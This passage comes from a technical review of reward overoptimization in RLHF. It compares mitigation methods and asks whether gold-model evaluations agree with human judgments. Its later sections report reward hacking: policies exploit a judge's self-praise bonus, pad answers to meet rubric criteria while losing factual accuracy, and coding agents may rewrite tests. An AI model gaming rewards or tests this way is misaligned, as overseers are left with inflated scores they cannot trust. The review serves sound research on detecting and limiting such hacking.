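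Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in each round was the most robust choice, but it limited how far optimization could go. Continuing from the previous policy saves computation, but policies that had overoptimized early often failed to recover. Developers using iterated RLHF may therefore still need early stopping within each round or a reliable way to discard a bad round.

The main expense is the new labels. Four rounds also take 24,000 PPO steps, and training on all the accumulated data each round means processing ten rounds' worth of comparisons (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) instead of four.

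In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to update the reward model without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. They found that pairs of responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, so these states carry some information about preferences.

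After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and trains the reward model to rank the first above the second. It updates only the scoring head and a small component that takes the hidden states as input, which keeps the added computation low. A second loss term spreads out the scores within a group, because they become too similar late in training.

In the reported results, adding R2M to RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.2 to 8.0%, the length-controlled win rate by 2.9 to 6.1%, and the win rate on TL;DR summaries by 6.3%. The smaller length-controlled gains suggest that longer answers account for part of the improvement. These figures don't distinguish a higher peak in performance from a slower decline after it.

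Using no new labels is also R2M's main weakness. Suppose the reward model gives a padded answer 3 points and a sound one 1 point. R2M treats the padded answer as preferred and trains the reward model to widen the gap. The hidden states may help the reward model adapt to a changing policy, but detecting that the original ranking was wrong requires outside information, such as a human judgment.

### The methods side by side

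In the table, evidence counts as stronger when experimenters tuned the baseline, measured peak scores and found the same result in more than one setting. "Unmeasured" means that an effect has only final scores or no policy-training results.

| Method | Location of the peak | Height of the peak | Later decline | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Prevented if strong enough | One run per coefficient | Moderate; sensitive to settings |
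| Early stopping | Unchanged | Unchanged | Avoided | Judgments of checkpoints | Follows from the curve |
| Larger reward model | Later | Higher | Starts later | More computation | Strong with gold models |
| Ensemble mean, shared pretraining | Often later | Usually higher | Reduced | Several reward models | Moderate |
| WCO and UWO | Later in PPO | Mixed | Varies by setup | Several reward models; λ for UWO | Moderate; studies disagree |
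| Ensemble mean, separate pretraining | Usually at a weaker KL penalty | Higher | Reduced | Several pretraining runs | Strongest among ensembles |
| AdvPO | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Small in a short run | One matrix; reference responses | Moderate for final quality |
| Diverse low-rank ensemble | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | None reported | Small add-ons, all run | Weak; did poorly in a later test |
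| WARM | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Delayed | Several models to train, one to run | Weak |
| PURM | 50% more steps | 5.6 points higher win rate | Unmeasured | One extra output | Weak to moderate; one setup |
| UARM | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Ratings and calibration data | None for policy training |
| RPO | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | One extra loss term | Weak; small final gains over DPO |
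| χPO | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Limited in theory | Changed loss; β hard to choose | Theoretical |
| Uncertainty-penalized DPO | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Several reward models | Weak; evaluator not independent |
| BSPO | Later than with a KL penalty | Higher | None observed | Extra output head; cutoff | Moderate; one research team |
| ξ-PPO, several rewards | Unmeasured | Slightly higher | Usually reduced | Gold scores and exploratory runs | Weak; small model, text metrics |
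| Log-sigmoid | Unmeasured | Higher at each KL in one study | Mixed | Reference level per prompt | Moderate; studies disagree |
| PAR | Decline starts later | Little change | Much reduced with PPO, less with GRPO | One reference response per prompt | Moderate for slower decline |
| Min-max scaling | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Delayed | Almost none | Weak |
| Rényi penalty | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Smoother training | Choice of order | Weak; artificial scores |
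| Iterated RLHF | Unmeasured | Higher, with shrinking gains | Reduced, still present | New labels and repeated training | Moderate; small models |
| R2M | Unclear | Unclear; higher win rates | Unclear | Small added component | Weak to moderate |

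## Whether results against a gold model carry over to people and to current training

Most of the curves showing gold reward rising and falling come from experiments in which a larger reward model stood in for people and the policy had 7 billion parameters or fewer. A developer needs to know whether people would rank the methods in the same order, and whether the results hold for newer training, in which GRPO often replaces PPO and the reward may come from a model judge or a program.

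### The case for a gold model

A gold model can score every checkpoint of every run, and it gives a response the same score every time. If researchers compare six methods with five seeds each and test ten checkpoints per run on 256 prompts, they have 76,800 responses to score. Scoring them with a gold model takes little effort, but people would have to make 76,800 judgments, or 230,400 if three people vote on each response.

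Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same analogy, that a small model imitating a large one should fail in much the same way as a large model imitating people.

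That argument covers errors due to limited capacity, but not errors that a reward model learns from its labels.

### Random noise and human habits

Some experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. If the better of two responses would normally win with probability p, it then wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. A response that leads by 2 points of reward wins 69% of the time instead of 88%, as if it led by only 0.8 points. The flips shrink the lead but never reverse it, so with enough comparisons the reward model would still rank the two correctly.

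Human habits don't average out the way random label flips do. Suppose hurried labelers pick the longer answer in a quarter of comparisons, whatever its quality, and judge the rest properly. Between two equally good answers, the longer one wins 62.5% of the time, so the reward model learns to give it about 0.5 points extra. More data only makes that bonus more certain, and an ensemble would not remove it. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate how well ensembles work with human labels.

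A gold model can also share the proxies' faults, as Eisenstein's large evaluator seemed to. Either problem could make a method score better with the gold model than it would with people.

### What people have judged

The studies of AdvPO and of one form of centering both used human judgments, but only on the pairs that GPT-4 left undecided.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* plots gold-model curves only for plain PPO and AdvPO. AdvPO did better by both standards, but comparing two methods gives little evidence of whether the standards would rank several methods alike.

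The human-assisted results also allow an indirect comparison of plain PPO and PPO with an ensemble penalty, through AdvPO's margin over each. The two margins were about the same on dialogues and identical on summaries, so the ensemble penalty seems to have done no better than plain PPO. In Coste's gold-model experiments, by contrast, UWO beat a single reward model in every setting. Gold models may therefore overstate the benefit of ensembles. However, the ensemble's reward models were less than half the size of the one used for plain PPO, which could also explain the difference.

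Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested centering without a bound in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. They sampled several responses from the starting model, subtracted the average score of those responses from the reward, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO. The table compares the result with ordinary PPO. People voted on the pairs that GPT-4 left undecided, and subtracting GPT-4's verdicts from the final ones gives their votes.

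| Prompts | GPT-4 alone: win / tie / loss (%) | With human votes: win / tie / loss (%) | Added by people: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness dialogues | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 10.7 / 4.0 |
| Helpfulness dialogues | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 37.4 / 24.2 |
| Summaries | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 20.0 / 19.0 |
| Safety prompts | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 12.0 / 13.0 |

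People split almost evenly on summaries and safety prompts, so nearly all of the advantage there came from GPT-4's verdicts. People favored centering on the harmlessness dialogues. The helpfulness row looks stronger, but its final figures are identical to those for a comparison with DPO on summaries, so one of the two may be a copying error. The final figures for summaries add up to 103%.

Shen and colleagues report an advantage of about 20% over PPO in human evaluation, but the annotators' votes support a much smaller one. Any gain is surprising, because centering alone made no difference in the log-sigmoid experiments. One possible reason for the gain is that Shen and colleagues also divided rewards by their running standard deviation. Centering removes the variation between prompts, so the divisor shrinks and the differences between rewards for the same prompt grow. If the KL penalty is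 added after this step, centering acts like lowering the KL coefficient.

### How far to trust a model judge

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 91% of comparisons, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%). The remaining 9% can still change a ranking if the disagreements all favor one method. If people were evenly split between two methods, GPT-4's judgments could then give the favored one a 59% win rate. RPO's win rates over DPO are 54 to 56%, so a bias of this kind could account for them.

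Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. In Shen's comparisons with PPO, GPT-4 gave no consistent winner in 49 to 69% of cases. Two good training methods often produce similar answers, so a judge is least reliable when comparing them.

Training can also make a judge less reliable. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known fault by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using the combined score as the proxy reward. The policy learned to exploit the fault in six of eight settings, where the proxy reward rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

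After training on instruction-following prompts with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus and 31.7 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the 8.5 after training without the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the exploit happened to match the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. In a parallel run on health questions, the Arena-Hard score did fall, so a model judge can detect some exploits and miss others.

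### Rubric rewards under GRPO

Rubric-based training replaces the reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it lies between 0 and 1. Rubric-based training with GRPO's normalization therefore already bounds, centers and rescales the reward, but it doesn't make the reward level off for good answers as PAR does.

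Overoptimization still occurred when Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the models on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the medical gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same benchmark rose to 72%. The science gold score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

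The proposed remedy, dropout, removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on any single criterion being rewarded every time. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria. The table gives gold scores without dropout and with about 50% dropout.

| Questions and model size | Peak, no dropout | Peak, dropout | Average over steps 400–600, no dropout | Average over steps 400–600, dropout |
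|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline and raises the peak by at most 2.3 points, much like PAR's effect on reward models. It works somewhat like an ensemble, because each step uses a different version of the reward, but the same judge grades every version. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve without making it fall, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out errors that change with the policy.

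Larger policies show the same problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They measured how often three stronger models unanimously rejected criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every policy size.

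A better judge helped more than the size of the policy did. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15 and 21%. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. This agrees with the gold-model finding that better reward models give later and higher peaks.

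The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. Both gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, that left the required point unstated, or that made a related but different point. Combining the judges might therefore leave many errors in place, although they may have erred on different answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no gold scores. They generated answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much the answers' probability under the policy dropped when the rubric was removed. In all four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the best panel score. If this holds elsewhere, early stopping would be a less demanding alternative to a new objective.

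### One panel with two verdicts

The same study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the form of the gold standard. Its panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the policy trained with the stronger judge above the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it compared answers using the medical rubrics. Without the rubrics, it ranked the starting model higher on 78.4% of prompts.

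On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Longer answers with more claims could therefore score well even if more of the claims were false.

A penalty for disagreement would probably not have caught this, because judges that apply the same rubric correctly will agree. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This doesn't show which of the two overall verdicts people would share, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out errors that the panel and the training judges have in common. They also trained only one seed per configuration.

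### Rewards checked by programs

A program can compute a reward by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, models can still exploit such rewards. A program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with fabricated reasoning, and a coding agent may be able to rewrite the tests.

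An uncertainty penalty doesn't help in these cases, because five copies of the same test suite all pass the same exploit and their scores have zero variance. Bounding has no effect either, since the reward is already 0 or 1. A threshold on the pass rate would stop the rate from rising further, but the policy could meet the threshold with exploits as easily as with real solutions.

GRPO's normalization can make exploitation worse. If one of 16 answers passes, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, while each failed answer gets −0.26. If half pass, each passing answer gets only 1. An exploit therefore gets an especially large boost when it passes the check on a problem the policy can't otherwise solve.

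Coverage-based methods have more to offer because their objectives depend on how unusual a response is as well as on its score. If the reference policy almost never rewrites a test, χPO's penalty would limit how common that behavior can become. It would equally limit correct solutions that the reference policy almost never finds, which developers often hope this kind of training will produce. These conclusions follow from how the objectives work, and experiments with program-checked rewards would have to confirm them.

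### Better policies and misleading audits

Developers can update a verifier as the policy changes, but they first have to measure whether it still works. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how that measurement can go wrong when success requires two conditions, F and M, and the verifier checks only F. The audit takes fresh answers from the policy and measures how often the verifier scores an answer that meets both conditions above one that doesn't. This measure, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

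Let q be the share of failed answers that already satisfy F. The audit's result is

AUC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross,

where A_own measures how well the verifier separates successes from answers that fail F, and A_cross how well it separates successes from answers that fail only M. A perfect verifier for F scores 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so its AUC is 1 − q/2. As the policy learns to satisfy F, q rises and the audit result approaches chance, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

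In their test on grade-school mathematics, F was the required answer format. Training raised the share of fully successful answers from 30% to 65% and q from 0.16 to 0.96. The format verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but its A_own stayed above 0.99.

The damage comes when a developer retrains the verifier in response to the low result. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that proposed programs for analyzing heart signals, where F meant staying within time and memory limits. The original verifiers identified violations perfectly on answers from the untrained policies. Retraining them on the improved policies' answers, labeled by overall success, lowered their AUC for F by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision-tree models. When the retrained verifiers filtered 16 candidates, the selected programs broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points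 more often.

Correct labels for F were not always enough, because the improved policies produced too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of answers from the untrained policies brought the AUC back to 1.00. This may help explain why cumulative data worked better than the latest comparisons alone in the iterated RLHF experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi. The verifiers were small, and the study did not retrain a language-model verifier or continue reinforcement learning with a retrained one.

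### Research at companies and use in products

Researchers at ByteDance helped develop both AdvPO and the centering method, and most of the team behind *Rubric Dropout* works at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The AdvPO and centering experiments used small models, under conditions very different from the training of current commercial systems. A company may also publish a method without using it in its products. Evidence of adoption would have to come from the training reports that developers publish with their models, if those reports describe the reward objective in enough detail to identify it.

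### Testing the rankings

Researchers could test whether gold-model rankings can be trusted by running the same experiment twice. A gold model would label the training comparisons and score the policies in the first run, as usual, and people would do both in the second. Both runs would use the same prompts, response pairs, policies and tuning budgets, and would compare methods including a tuned KL penalty, an ensemble penalty, AdvPO, PAR, BSPO and a larger reward model.

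People would compare whole answers without knowing which method produced them, and each method's best checkpoint would be chosen using a separate set of prompts. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 judgments. Comparing each of five methods against the tuned KL penalty at five checkpoints would therefore take about 20,000 judgments, less than half the number of comparisons in Coste's training set. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show how much of any difference between the rankings is due to chance.

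The two versions should agree on which methods raise the peak and which one looks best at the end of training. If ensembles did well only when the gold model supplied the labels, consistent human errors would be the likely cause. Using the gold model to also score the policies trained on human labels would distinguish that cause from a fault in the gold model's scoring. Another run, with GRPO and a policy of at least 30 billion parameters, could test whether the ranking holds when the algorithm and scale change.
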